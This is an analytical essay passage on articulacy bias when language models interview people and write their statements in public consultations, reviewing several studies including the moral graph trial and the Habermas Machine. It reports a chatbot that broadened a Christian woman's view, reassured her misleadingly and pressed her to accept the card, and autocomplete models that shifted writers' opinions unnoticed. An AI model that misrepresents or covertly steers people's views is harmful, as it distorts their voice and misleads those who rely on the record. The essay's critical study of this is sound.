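Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and balanced the sample by age, sex and political affiliation. The whole process, including judging stories about other people's values, took a median of 15 minutes. Ninety-seven per cent reached a card, 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process, and 95 per cent felt that their merged card represented them well.

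These figures count against the view that most people can't explain their values, however much help they get. They don't show whether the help worked equally well for everyone, because the study reports no results by education, first language or writing skill. It found no link between how ideological a person's first message was, as rated by a model, and how well represented they later felt. An earlier account of the same trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, reports that Republicans endorsed their values even more strongly than Democrats did, but a comparison by party doesn't show whether the help worked for people like Derek, who could belong to either one.

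A high average is compatible with a large gap between people who find writing hard and everyone else. Suppose that 100 of the 500 participants found writing hard, and that 65 per cent of them felt well represented, compared with 95 per cent of the rest. The overall figure would still be 89 per cent. The 3 per cent who never reached a card amount to 15 people. If they all came from that group of 100, the interview would have failed for 15 per cent of the people it was best placed to help. There is no evidence that either happened, but the published averages would be the same if they had.

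The choice of website probably matters too. People on Prolific read instructions and type answers for money, so people who avoid forms are unlikely to be there, and balancing the sample by age or party won't bring them in. The Meaning Alignment Institute released data about its participants. If the data include schooling, somebody could make the missing comparison without new interviews.

### Compared with a plain survey question

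A larger experiment directly tested follow-up questions from a chatbot. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) recruited Americans from a commercial panel in July 2024, with quotas to match the adult population on gender, age and education. They collected 1,803 complete interviews. They randomly divided people into three groups. One group answered ordinary survey questions about the most important national issue, the economy, news sources and their job. In the second, a chatbot could ask one follow-up to each answer, usually a request for more detail. In the third, the chatbot categorized each answer and asked the person to confirm the category. The chatbot used a version of GPT-3, which was already old at the time.

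Coders who didn't know which group an answer came from rated answers about national issues and the economy as more specific and better explained when people were asked follow-ups. The follow-ups lengthened the average interview from about three minutes to six. Most of the extra words were ones other people in the survey also used, which suggests that people elaborated on what they had said more than they added new ideas. That is fine for someone like Derek, who has reasons but leaves them out.

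Follow-ups raised the dropout rate by only 2 to 3 percentage points, and only at the first question. Barari and colleagues detected no difference in this effect between subgroups, so there is no sign that the chatbot drove away less educated people in particular. People with a bachelor's degree and people over 60 found the interview slightly less easy because of the follow-ups. Perhaps the graduates felt they had already answered.

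But the effects on the amount and variety of people's words were also nearly the same in every subgroup. If everyone gains equally, the gap between more and less articulate people doesn't change. This is only weak evidence that the gap remained, because word counts don't measure fidelity. Two people can gain the same number of words while only one of them gets an important reason across.

The chatbot also asked a follow-up after at least 96 per cent of answers to every question, so it would have given Joan as much help as Derek. A chatbot that thanked Joan and moved on would waste less of her time and should do more to narrow the gap.

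People may say a model has understood them when it hasn't. In the group that confirmed categories, people agreed with the reason the chatbot named for their view of the economy 96 per cent of the time, but independent coders agreed only 67 per cent of the time. Barari and colleagues attribute the difference to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey suggests. People know better than coders what they meant, so some of the disagreement may come from coders' mistakes. But people chose "none of the above" less than 5 per cent of the time, while coders thought it right for 10 to 40 per cent of answers, which does look like acquiescence.

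The 89 and 95 per cent figures in the moral graph study may therefore be somewhat too high. If people who are unsure of their own words are also quicker to accept someone else's, the figures will be most inflated for the people whose records need checking.

Follow-up questions may not need a language model. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI interviewers that speak, describes conflicting results. In one 2024 study, GPT-4 was worse at drawing out detailed feedback than a fixed list of follow-ups, while two other studies suggest that model-written questions can make answers deeper. Newer models may well ask better questions, but anyone testing one should include a group that only sees "Can you give an example?" under the answer box, since that is free and might provide much of the benefit.

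### Compared with a human interviewer

Comparing a language model with human interviewers is a harder test, and there is less evidence on it. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview with either a small language model or a trained but non-expert person in the next room. Both followed the same guide, which asked about times when the students had needed help with their studies. The interviews took about as long in both groups, but the model asked more than twice as many questions and elicited about 65 per cent more text. *AInterviewer* (2026), a paper on the software, attributes the extra text to the time that human interviewers need to compose each question.

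Guven and colleagues found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students they could not rule out a difference of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Because all the participants were at university, the experiment can't show whether a model helps less educated people more or less than a human interviewer does.

Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, 22 times in total. Being able to skip without embarrassment might keep Derek in the interview, or it might let him leave out the answer he most needed help with. On the first day, the software also malfunctioned in four interviews, repeating questions and in one case producing long, irrelevant passages. The researchers discarded all four. Joan would probably realise that the program was faulty, but a less confident person who gets the same question twice may conclude that his first answer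 was wrong.

Neither Barari's nor Guven's team measured how often the model asked leading questions, though Guven and colleagues told both kinds of interviewer to avoid them. The moral graph interview carries some risk of leading participants because its designers wanted it to move people away from rules and slogans. The Meaning Alignment Institute gives the example of someone who answers the abortion question with "Talk to the local religious leader", and suggests the underlying reason may be that the girl should have wise mentors in her life. That could be right, but a participant who thinks only a priest has the authority to advise her has to notice that this reason leaves out the priest. Objecting to the omission then takes some articulacy, as does objecting to a story that an interviewer has reworked.

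People may feel freer with an AI interviewer than with a human one. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 47 per cent of 66 people who had finished an AI interview said they felt less pressure than they would with a human researcher, and 65 per cent liked being able to answer at their own pace. But when asked to compare the two, 38 per cent leaned towards a human interviewer and 20 per cent towards the AI. The views of people who gave up halfway are unknown.

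A model can keep asking questions after the person answering has grown tired. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) used the same AI interviewer to ask some people 123 questions and others 46. Both groups gave similar ratings at the end of the call, but in a later survey far more of those who had the short version looked back on it favourably. They also thought the AI was better at understanding them, although a check of the recordings found no substantial difference in its behaviour. This is another reason not to treat feeling understood as proof of being understood. The result also suggests a limit on follow-ups, and *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) warns that personalised questions can lengthen a survey until it overwhelms people. Ten extra questions are a mild nuisance to Joan but may be more than Derek can face, since every answer takes him more effort.

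### Typing, speech and dialect

Typing adds another difficulty, especially on a phone, which people used for 65 per cent of the completed interviews in Barari's experiment. Guven and colleagues allowed only one message per question, to encourage complete answers. This makes the transcript tidier, but it pushes participants back towards composing a paragraph. Someone who thinks in short bursts would do better if they could send several messages in a row.

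Speaking spares people the spelling and the keyboard, and an AI interviewer on the phone can repeat or explain a question to somebody who reads badly. But software usually has to turn the speech into text before a language model can work with it. Suppose that an answer depends on *k* important words, and that the software gets each of them wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them come through correctly is

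*(1 − e)ᵏ*

With ten important words and an error rate of 5 per cent, the chance of transcribing them all correctly is about 60 per cent. At 15 per cent it falls to about 20 per cent. These error rates are invented, but they show how a moderate difference in recognition between two accents could become a large difference in how often answers are transcribed accurately. Some errors also do much more harm than others. "You can't force him" and "you can force him" differ by one small sound, and the interviewer will follow up on whichever it receives. Showing people the transcript lets them correct it, but this is little use to those who chose to speak because they have trouble reading.

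Written dialect can cause similar trouble. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or in another language, citing 2024 work by Hofmann and colleagues and by Fleisig and colleagues. Models have changed a lot since then, so those findings don't measure how an organiser's chosen model will perform, but they are a reason to test it. If the model misreads an answer during an interview, it will ask a follow-up about something the person never said. A confident person will correct it, but others may go along with it, and the rest of the interview then builds on the mistake.

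Tessler and colleagues suggest having the system ask for more information when it is unsure what someone prefers. This is a sensible way to direct help to the people who need it without pestering Joan, but it works only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. If it confidently misreads a dialect phrase, it won't ask about it.

A related problem, described by Sharoff, is that models tend to produce wording that is common in their training texts. A model that restates a dialect speaker's answer before asking the next question may therefore replace an unusual word with a more common one that means something slightly different.

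Differences between languages can be larger still. The iDEM project used Salamandra to rewrite its sentences because the model handled Catalan, Italian and Spanish better, so organisers shouldn't assume that a model they have used in English will work well in other languages. Guven and colleagues held all their interviews in English. Klingefjord and colleagues interviewed only Americans, and say it is still unknown how well their process would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

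If a council offers the same AI interview in English and Somali, an eloquent Somali speaker may get clumsier questions and a poorer record than a less eloquent English speaker. This is still articulacy bias, because the process relies on the model to read people's answers. The council should ask several Somali speakers to try the interview before it opens, and have a Somali speaker available for anyone the model keeps misunderstanding.

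## Letting a language model write the statement

After an interview, somebody has to turn what Derek said into a text that will represent him in the later steps. If a language model writes it, his spelling and short sentences no longer count against him. But the model also chooses which of his points to include and how to word them, so the text could be well written and still not quite match his view.

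Suppose Derek says only "Ask what's up with him first." The model could write, "Before doing anything else, the parent should ask the boy what is wrong," which is Derek's view in a full sentence. It could also write, "Parents should create a safe space for open dialogue, free from judgement or punishment." Some readers would prefer this version, but Derek never ruled out punishment, and he thinks rules may come later.

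A ban on additions would prevent the second version, but it would also leave Derek's record nearly as thin as his answer. He holds all of Joan's reasons, so a model that guessed them would make his record more faithful. But another man might write the same six words without holding any of those reasons, and the model can't tell the two apart without asking. It should therefore add a reason only if the person has had a real chance to reject it.

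### Four checks on a rewritten answer

Anyone who has both the person's own words and the finished record can compare them by asking four questions:

1. What did the model add? Every reason, feeling or recommendation in the record should come from something the person said, or from a suggestion they accepted separately.
2. What did it drop? A summary has to leave things out, but not the person's main reason or a condition they insisted on.
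3. Did the scope change? The record should cover the same people and situations as the original, and be about as firm. "Never" shouldn't turn into "be careful about".
4. Does the record still tell this person apart from others? If people who disagree about the question could all sign it, it no longer shows what this person thinks.

The fourth question identifies records that are accurate line by line but too general to be useful. Similarity alone isn't a fault, because Joan and Derek agree and their records should be similar.

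All four questions compare texts, but a change of wording does harm only if it changes what readers take from the text. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) therefore treats distortion as a systematic difference in how people perceive a writer and the writer's opinions. An organiser could test for this by showing some readers Derek's answer and others the model's version, then asking both groups what he would tell the parent to do.

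### The "Religious Adherence" card

Klingefjord and colleagues published one full interview from their moral graph trial. In it, a Christian woman discussed how a chatbot should answer the Christian girl who is considering an abortion. She first said that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder. The interviewer asked for a personal story, and she cited the commandment against killing. When it asked again, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and more concerned about herself.

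She had since matured in her faith and changed her mind. She remembered being scared and worried and said she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions. She now thought about how others would feel and looked to the Bible when she didn't know what to do. The chatbot then showed her a card titled "Religious Adherence".

| Line on the card | Nearest thing she had said | What changed |
|---|---|---|
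| The chatbot should help users adhere to their religious beliefs | The girl should do what Jesus would want and not have an abortion | Her view of abortion is missing, and Christianity has become any religion |
| Situations where religious beliefs guide the user's decisions | The Bible shows Christians what to do in almost any circumstance | The Bible has become religious belief in general |
| Feelings of loyalty and blessing | She had felt scared and worried, and the Bible makes her more confident | Loyalty and blessing are additions |
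| Actions that align with the user's beliefs | Reading the Bible keeps Christians on the right path | Close to her meaning, but again for any religion |
| Consequences of not adhering to those beliefs | She had not fully considered the outcome of her actions | Concern about what an action leads to has become concern about disobedience |

The card leaves out the sanctity of life, the baby's pain and soul, and her concern for other people. It also leaves out her pregnancy scare, which is probably better for her. Omitting "life is sacred" is hard to justify even by the designers' own standard. They wanted cards to state what a person cares about for its own sake, and the sanctity of life seems to fit that better than adherence to a religion does.

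The card does worst on the fourth question. A devout Muslim or Buddhist could sign it, and so could a Christian whose church accepts abortion in some circumstances. If the girl belonged to such a church, a chatbot that followed this card might help her decide to have the abortion, which the woman whose interview produced the card had called murder.

She noticed the change of scope herself. She first replied "Yes exactly", but added that this held only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide its conversations with everyone, and asked whether she was satisfied with it. She said no. It then asked her to think only about its conversations with her, and she agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her and closed the interview. The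 printed card doesn't include this limit, and Klingefjord and colleagues print no corrected version.

The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading. The project was meant to combine people's cards into a graph for training a model that would answer everybody, so she was asked to approve the card for a use nobody had planned.

Even the additions are hard to trace, because the software sometimes gave a participant a card first written for somebody else. "Loyalty" and "blessing" may have come from another person's interview or from the model.

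One interview can't show how often this happens. This one was probably harder than most, because the designers' software had rated her opening message the most ideological answer to the abortion question.

### The designers' defence

Klingefjord and colleagues present this interview as a success. They argue that people often pick up slogans through peer pressure or rhetoric, and that the values underneath are more personal and less likely to conflict. On this view, leaving "murder" out of the card removes the slogan and keeps the value, and they call the result a substantial reduction in ideology. Other participants then judged a related card, "Faith-anchored personal growth", to be wiser. Under that card, the chatbot should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of conscience.

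The argument works for people who repeat something they have barely thought about, but this woman had changed her mind after a frightening experience and could describe how. The prompt that rated answers for ideology also counted strong judgements about other people's lives as a sign of it. By that standard, almost anyone who believes abortion is murder will look ideological, however carefully they have thought about it.

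The designers also report that 89 per cent of participants endorsed the result, but they describe this figure in two ways. In the body of the paper, participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent agreed that the position of their own value was fair. An appendix says the 89 per cent endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. These claims differ because a person can accept that a vote was fair and still think the other side was wrong.

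A better defence of removing her limit is that a public chatbot shouldn't treat Christians and Muslims differently. Many people would agree, but organisers can record a view and then decline to act on it, as councils often do. If the record omits the limit, nobody can see that she was overruled or count how many others wanted the same thing.

The graph might also restore some of the limit, because it ties each judgement between cards to a context, and a context could mention Christians. However, a model writes the contexts from the question without asking the participant, and the designers want cards to carry over to new situations. In the designers' test, people chose cards written for a different question as often as cards written for theirs, at about 38 per cent each.

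To their credit, they published the transcript, which made these criticisms possible. Most organisers who use a model to write statements publish only the statements.

### Suggestions that appear while people write

The moral graph chatbot wrote its card after the conversation. Many writing tools help earlier, by suggesting the next few words in grey while a person types. If the suggestions favour one opinion, they can affect the text and what the writer thinks afterwards.

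In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned people to write alone, with a model that argued social media is good, or with one that argued it is bad. The model was GPT-3, with hidden instructions that kept it arguing for its assigned view even when the writer disagreed. A separate group of 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence.

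People who wrote with the favourable model were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical model had an equally large effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of the effect. Just 11.5 per cent of writers' sentences came entirely from the model, and the effect was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on the task.

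Their opinions shifted too. In a later survey, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Both shifts were small by conventional standards, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, but in a consultation where everyone uses the same tool, a shift of that size could decide a close result.

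Most people didn't notice that the model's suggestions were unbalanced. Among those whose views the suggestions contradicted, only 30 per cent noticed the imbalance, and about 20 per cent thought the model had influenced them. Only 10 per cent noticed the imbalance when the suggestions supported their views.

The model in this experiment was built to be biased, and people have fairly loose opinions on the topic it covered. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test in two experiments with 2,582 people in all, and attitudes again moved towards the model's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which reported the study's publication in a journal in March 2026. So the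 effect isn't confined to subjects people hardly care about.

Digital Watch's summary, *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in attitudes. A notice on the form that the AI may be biased is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. The summary also reports that the suggestions moved people more than ready-made arguments did.

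Nobody knows exactly why this happens. Jakesch and colleagues found that the model affected people's writing from the first sentence, whereas good arguments would probably have persuaded them gradually. People may infer their opinions partly from what they have just written. *Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes that suggestions draw attention to one way of seeing the issue just when a writer is looking for ideas. It adds that a personalised suggestion expresses the model's framing through the writer's own tone and experience, though the paper's evidence isn't strictly causal. If that is right, a model that imitated Derek's way of talking would produce a more convincing record and make its additions harder for him to spot.

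### What happened to Diwali and biryani

A model can shift people's writing in one direction without being instructed to. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants wrote without AI. The others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, a newer model than the one Jakesch and colleagues used.

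The first food the model suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Participants usually ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they wanted, but the suggestions still changed how they wrote about it. One person writing without suggestions described Diwali through the worship of the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and cows. Another, who had suggestions, wrote of family gatherings, joyous celebrations and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". Similarly, an account of biryani written without suggestions included the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while one written with them had general praise for its rich flavours and spices.

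Agarwal and colleagues measured this across all the texts by scoring how similar Indian and American texts were in meaning, with 1 meaning a match. The average rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Indians who used the model also moved further towards the way Americans wrote without it than Americans who used it moved towards the way Indians wrote.

They then trained a simple program to guess a writer's country, which comes close to automating the fourth check. Its accuracy fell from 90.6 to 83.5 per cent when people used suggestions. For the leave emails, which mentioned no festivals or dishes that would reveal the writer's country, it fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Labelling everyone in the assisted group Indian would have been right about 55 per cent of the time, so the emails had lost most of what distinguished writers from the two countries.

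Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain this, because errors fell by about the same amount in both groups. The samples were small, though, and 85 per cent of the Indian participants had degrees. The experiment shows what can happen to fluent writers from a different culture, but not what happens to people who struggle to write. They might lose more, because they would accept more suggestions, or less, because they would have included fewer details to begin with.

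In a consultation, losing detail matters most when the detail is what the person wants to convey. If an indigenous hunter explains where his practice comes from, his statement needs to keep the particulars, because "respect for cultural traditions" wouldn't help an official decide anything.

### Rewording a message someone has already written

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, found a much more benign effect. In October 2022 they paired 1,574 people with someone who disagreed with them about gun regulation to chat online. In half of the experiment, one partner had an assistant built on GPT-3. After that person wrote a message, the assistant offered three rephrasings. One restated the other side's point, one acknowledged that the other person could reasonably disagree, and one was more polite. People could send any of these, edit them or keep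 their own words.

They accepted about two thirds of the suggestions. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and both people became more willing to let opponents express and advocate their views. Opinions about gun policy didn't change. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, found a similar pattern when they used a model to vary the tone, justification and willingness to compromise in political texts. People wrote better replies to some versions, but the researchers found no evidence that attitudes changed. However, they tested how a text affects its readers, not its writer.

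Argyle and colleagues also report that the rewordings changed the tone of messages but not their topics. That is reassuring, but it is a looser test than the four checks, because "every gun sale needs a background check" and "most gun sales should probably have one" share a topic. The accepted versions contained more hedges and more expressions of agreement than the originals. Hedging is polite in a chat, but it makes a firm opinion look weaker in a record that officials will count.

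Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite this experiment when they write that models can help participants articulate positions they struggle to express. Their principle that AI should add to people's own judgement without replacing it is sensible. But the people in the gun chats had already expressed their positions, and the assistant made their wording more courteous, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can help someone like Derek.

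### Why the results differ

| | Jakesch and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues | Argyle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model helped | During writing | During writing | After the person had written a message |
| Its instructions | Argue for one side | Continue the text | Keep the content and change the tone |
| What the writer could choose from | One suggestion at a time | One suggestion at a time | Three rewordings and the original |
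| What changed | Arguments and later opinions | Style and cultural detail | Tone, but not policy opinions |

Jakesch's and Argyle's teams both used GPT-3, so the age of the model can't explain why opinions moved in Jakesch's experiment and not in Argyle's. The strength of people's opinions may explain some of the difference. Argyle's participants knew they were talking to an opponent about guns, which probably made them hold on to their views. But opinions also moved in the experiments that covered the death penalty, so strength of opinion is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

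The instructions and the timing look more important. Only Jakesch's and Williams-Ceci's teams set out to make a model argue for a side. Timing could matter because someone still looking for the next word, unlike someone who has already written a message, has nothing to compare the suggestion with. No experiment here changed the timing alone, so its effect is still a guess. Researchers could test it fairly cheaply by giving two groups the same model and instructions and having one group finish a draft first.

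de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, recommend the same order on theoretical grounds. People should first work out their ideas alone, and only then let a model help to express them, because early suggestions lead everybody towards the same framing. This is good advice for Joan. For Derek, working alone is the difficult part. He could speak into a phone, or jot down a few fragments and stop, as long as the organisers keep whatever he produces before the model sees it.

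GPT-3 and GPT-4o are old. A newer model would probably be better at keeping to a person's meaning when told to, but also at writing something so plausible that the person doesn't object.

### Why "does this represent you?" is a weak check

Organisers usually guard against these problems by showing people the finished statement and asking whether it represents them. In the moral graph trial, most people said it did. For several reasons, someone might still approve a statement that misrepresents them.

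Agreeing with an interviewer is polite, and the woman in the abortion interview seems to have been fairly cooperative. When the chatbot asked whether certain things opened up new possibilities, she replied that they would "open up new possibilities". When it asked whether the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values, she said it did both. These answers show that she was willing to go along with a question, but an interviewer can learn little from them about what she would have said unprompted.

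Accepting the card is also the quickest way to finish. She had already sent seven messages by the time she saw her card, and the chatbot responded to each objection with another question. It asked her three times whether she accepted the card. People who find writing tiring have more reason than others to give in.

Fluent wording adds to the difficulty, because people who doubt their own wording may assume that the polished version is better. In the social media experiment, even when the model's output contradicted people's views, only 15 per cent said the model lacked knowledge or expertise. A single statement also gives people nothing to compare it with. "Parents should create a safe space for open dialogue" sounds fine to Derek until he sees it next to "ask the boy what is wrong before deciding on a punishment".

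A little probability shows how much this matters. After someone says yes, the odds that the record is faithful are

*P(faithful | yes) / P(unfaithful | yes) = [P(yes | faithful) / P(yes | unfaithful)] × [P(faithful) / P(unfaithful)]*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of records are faithful, and that people accept 98 per cent of the faithful ones and 80 per cent of the unfaithful ones. A yes then raises the chance that a record is faithful from 70 to only 74 per cent, while a no lowers it to 19 per cent. So when people approve records easily, an objection is much stronger evidence than an agreement, and an interviewer that argues with objections discards its best evidence. The chatbot should have changed the woman's card as soon as she said no.

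It is better to give people a choice of statements, because picking between versions takes much less skill than explaining what is wrong with a single one. The organisers could show two or three versions, one of them in the person's own words, and ask which is closest to what the person meant and what is wrong with it. They could also include a version with a deliberate mistake, such as a missing condition, to see whether the person notices.

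Asking about a particular case is often better still. Asking "If a Muslim girl asked the same question, should the chatbot encourage her to follow her own religion?" would have exposed the fault in the card at once, and anybody can answer that question. For Derek, the question might be whether the parent may still take the computer away after talking to the boy.

Organisers can also ask the person to explain the record in their own words, or ask again a few days later when they are less tired. Both take time, and explaining the record needs some articulacy, so an organiser with a small budget should probably start with the particular case.

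### Whether there is a finished view to copy

The discussion so far assumes that people have a view before anyone writes it down. Charles Taylor, the philosopher whose account of values Klingefjord and colleagues build on, gives a reason to doubt this. In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), he argued that describing what we care about is unlike describing a table, because we often begin with a vague sense that something matters, and the words we find for it change that sense.

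A man visits his mother every Sunday and calls it a duty. His daughter suggests he goes because he is grateful to his mother. He thinks about it and agrees, and from then on he stays longer and minds the drive less. He already felt something like gratitude, but the feeling does not seem to have been fully formed before his daughter named it.

If values work like this, a record can't always be a copy of what the person already valued, and a mismatch isn't necessarily the model's error. The model might have helped the woman discover that her religion mattered more to her than the rule about abortion did. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants finished with a clearer idea of what was important to them, as one would expect if the interview had helped them work it out.

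But Taylor thought that an attempt to express what we care about still has to be faithful to the sense we started from, and that it can be shallow, distorted or self-deceiving. The card doesn't meet this fairly demanding standard.

Parts of the woman's view were already clear. She said in plain words that abortion is murder, and she limited the card to Christians each time the chatbot asked about it. Taylor's argument might excuse a model that helps a person find words for a half-formed view, but it can't excuse one that leaves out what she has already said clearly.

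She also never took up the new wording. The man who visits his mother starts to think of his visits as gratitude and behaves differently, but the woman went on talking about false gods and fellow Christians after seeing "loyalty and blessing". If the card had changed her values, one would expect some sign of it in what she said next.

Acceptance alone can't be the standard either. The people who wrote about social media accepted the model's words, and some came to agree with them, but the experimenters had randomly chosen which side the model favored. If whatever people end up believing counts as what they really valued, then steering them could never misrepresent them.

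Taylor's point does help in Derek's case if he has a strong but vague feeling that the boy deserves a hearing. A model could offer him two statements, "a child should be able to explain himself before anyone punishes him" and "you can't fix a problem until you know what it is", and ask which is closer to what he feels. If he picks the first and later applies it unprompted to a girl accused of cheating, he has made the model's words his own.

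An inequality remains even when Joan and Derek are both happy with their records. Joan finds her own words, while Derek chooses among words that a model supplies. If finding words helps to form values, Joan controls how hers take shape, and the process influences Derek's values more than hers.

### Scribes, interpreters and facilitators

People who can't easily write or speak for themselves have always depended on others to do it, and those helpers also rephrase what they are told. A fair test of a language model would therefore compare it with these helpers.

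Court interpreters usually work under the strictest rules, with professional codes that generally require them to convey everything a witness says, including hesitations and rudeness, and to add nothing. This protects the witness from having the interpreter's account substituted for her own, but it doesn't make her more articulate, since a good interpreter will turn a rambling answer in Somali into a rambling answer in English.

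A scribe who writes letters for people who can't write does more than take down their words. He knows how officials expect a complaint to look, so he puts the date and the request at the top and leaves out the story about the neighbour. These changes make the letter more effective. A facilitator who condenses two minutes of talk into five words on a flip chart changes even more. The activists who described the residents of Losheng in the language of social movements had the same power to reshape what people said, on a larger scale.

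A human scribe is in some ways easier to correct than a language model. Someone at a meeting can watch the facilitator write and say "that's not what I said", and the facilitator can notice a frown, a shrug or doubt in a voice and ask about it. But human scribes also get tired, look down on the people they are helping, and have their own opinions on subjects such as parenting. Some participants would be too embarrassed to ask a person to rewrite a sentence a fourth time, but might readily ask a model.

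The clearest difference is that one model can write everybody's record. Suppose that several writers share the work equally, that each has a habitual slant, and that these slants are independent and average out to zero. The error in the average of all the records is then roughly

*expected squared error = τ²/m + σ²/n*

where *τ²* is the variance of the writers' slants, *m* is the number of writers, *σ²* is the variance of the random slips in single records and *n* is the number of records. With 500 records the slips almost disappear. With 25 facilitators, the slants mostly cancel as well. With one model, *m* is 1 and nothing cancels, so its slant would have to be only a fifth as large as a typical facilitator's to do equally well.

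Twenty-five facilitators from the same profession, and probably the same few universities, will share many habits. They may all write "engage with stakeholders" where a participant said "ask us". Adding facilitators doesn't cancel a slant they have in common. Using several models may not help much either if their makers trained them on similar text.

A model's consistency is also an advantage, because researchers can measure its slant before anyone relies on it. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates taken from real requests for writing help, making almost 2.5 million prompts that test which way a model leans when nobody has told it to take a side. An organiser needs only a few hundred invented answers to the homework question, half strict and half lenient, to see whether the model softens one kind more than the other, though even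 that is more than anyone could ask a facilitator to work through.

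## Whether better wording gains more influence when statements are combined

Once Derek and Joan each have a record, the organisers still have to combine everyone's records into one result. If the organisers or a language model write a joint text from them, a long or well-argued record may influence that text more than a short one, even when both are accurate.

Articulate people could gain more influence when statements are combined simply because they write more. Suppose Joan writes her 120 words, Derek writes his six, and three other people write 65 words each. Joan has supplied 37 per cent of the text and Derek 2 per cent. A model that drew on the statements in proportion to their length would give Joan twenty times as much space as Derek. Designers have tried to prevent this by giving each person a vote, real or simulated, on what the model writes.

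### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works like a mediator who meets each side of a dispute separately, because the participants never talk to each other. A group of about five people takes a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and goes through these steps:

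1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private, of between 10 and 200 words. The average was 65.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements (32, for example) from the opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. The software treats the predicted rankings as votes, and shows the group the drafts that do best.
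5. The participants rank those drafts themselves, and the winner goes back to them.
6. Each person writes a critique of the winner. The software drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account, and the participants rank those too.

Derek's answer to the homework question would be four words too short. Otherwise the fifth step protects him quite well, because his real ranking counts as much as Joan's, whatever the software predicted, and he only has to read the drafts, not write one. But he can choose only among drafts that got through the simulated election.

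In one experiment, one member of each of 75 groups acted as a mediator and wrote a statement to rival the machine's, after training and with the promise of a bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and length affected how participants ranked and rated statements. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more after the researchers adjusted for length. But length could distort the results of any process in which people rate each other's statements, because nobody there will adjust Joan's score for having written twenty times as much as Derek.

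A separate group of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the human mediators' statements. They did not rate either kind significantly higher for summarising the opinions fairly or for including the minority's view.

### How much weight the minority got

To find out whose opinions shaped the group statements, the researchers converted texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. Tessler and colleagues summarise the results in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). Statements based on the first opinions gave each side weight in proportion to its size. After the critiques, the statements tended to give the minority more than its share. In a group split four to one, the lone dissenter would typically have had more than a fifth of the weight.

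This is probably because people who are happy with a draft have little to add, while those who dislike it explain what is wrong. In an experiment with another 245 people, groups preferred revisions based on their critiques to revisions from a version of the machine that was not given the critiques.

However, a view can get space in the statement without influencing other people. Support for the majority's position grew during the process, even though the revised statements incorporated the minority's critiques.

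These findings also concern people with less common opinions, who may write very well. The machine can use much more from a dissenter who names the sentence she objects to and supplies a better one than from one who writes "don't agree". The extra weight may therefore go mainly to articulate dissenters. Researchers could check this by comparing long and short critiques from people on the same side. They would need to interpret the results carefully, because two texts may have similar embeddings partly because they use similar phrases, and the machine is more likely to write like Joan than like Derek.

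### Predicting how Derek would vote

The simulated election is fair only if the model predicts everyone's preferences about equally well. The 2026 paper compares uneven prediction to a confusing ballot that some voters find harder to fill in than others. Tessler and colleagues warn that if the model misreads people who struggle to articulate their views, the result may favour more articulate people. They do not report a test of this.

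The risk is serious because it can arise even if the model isn't prejudiced against anyone's opinion. Suppose three of five people prefer draft A and two prefer draft B. Suppose also that the model predicts a person's preference correctly 90 per cent of the time when it interprets their statements well and 65 per cent of the time when it interprets them badly, and that its errors are random and independent.

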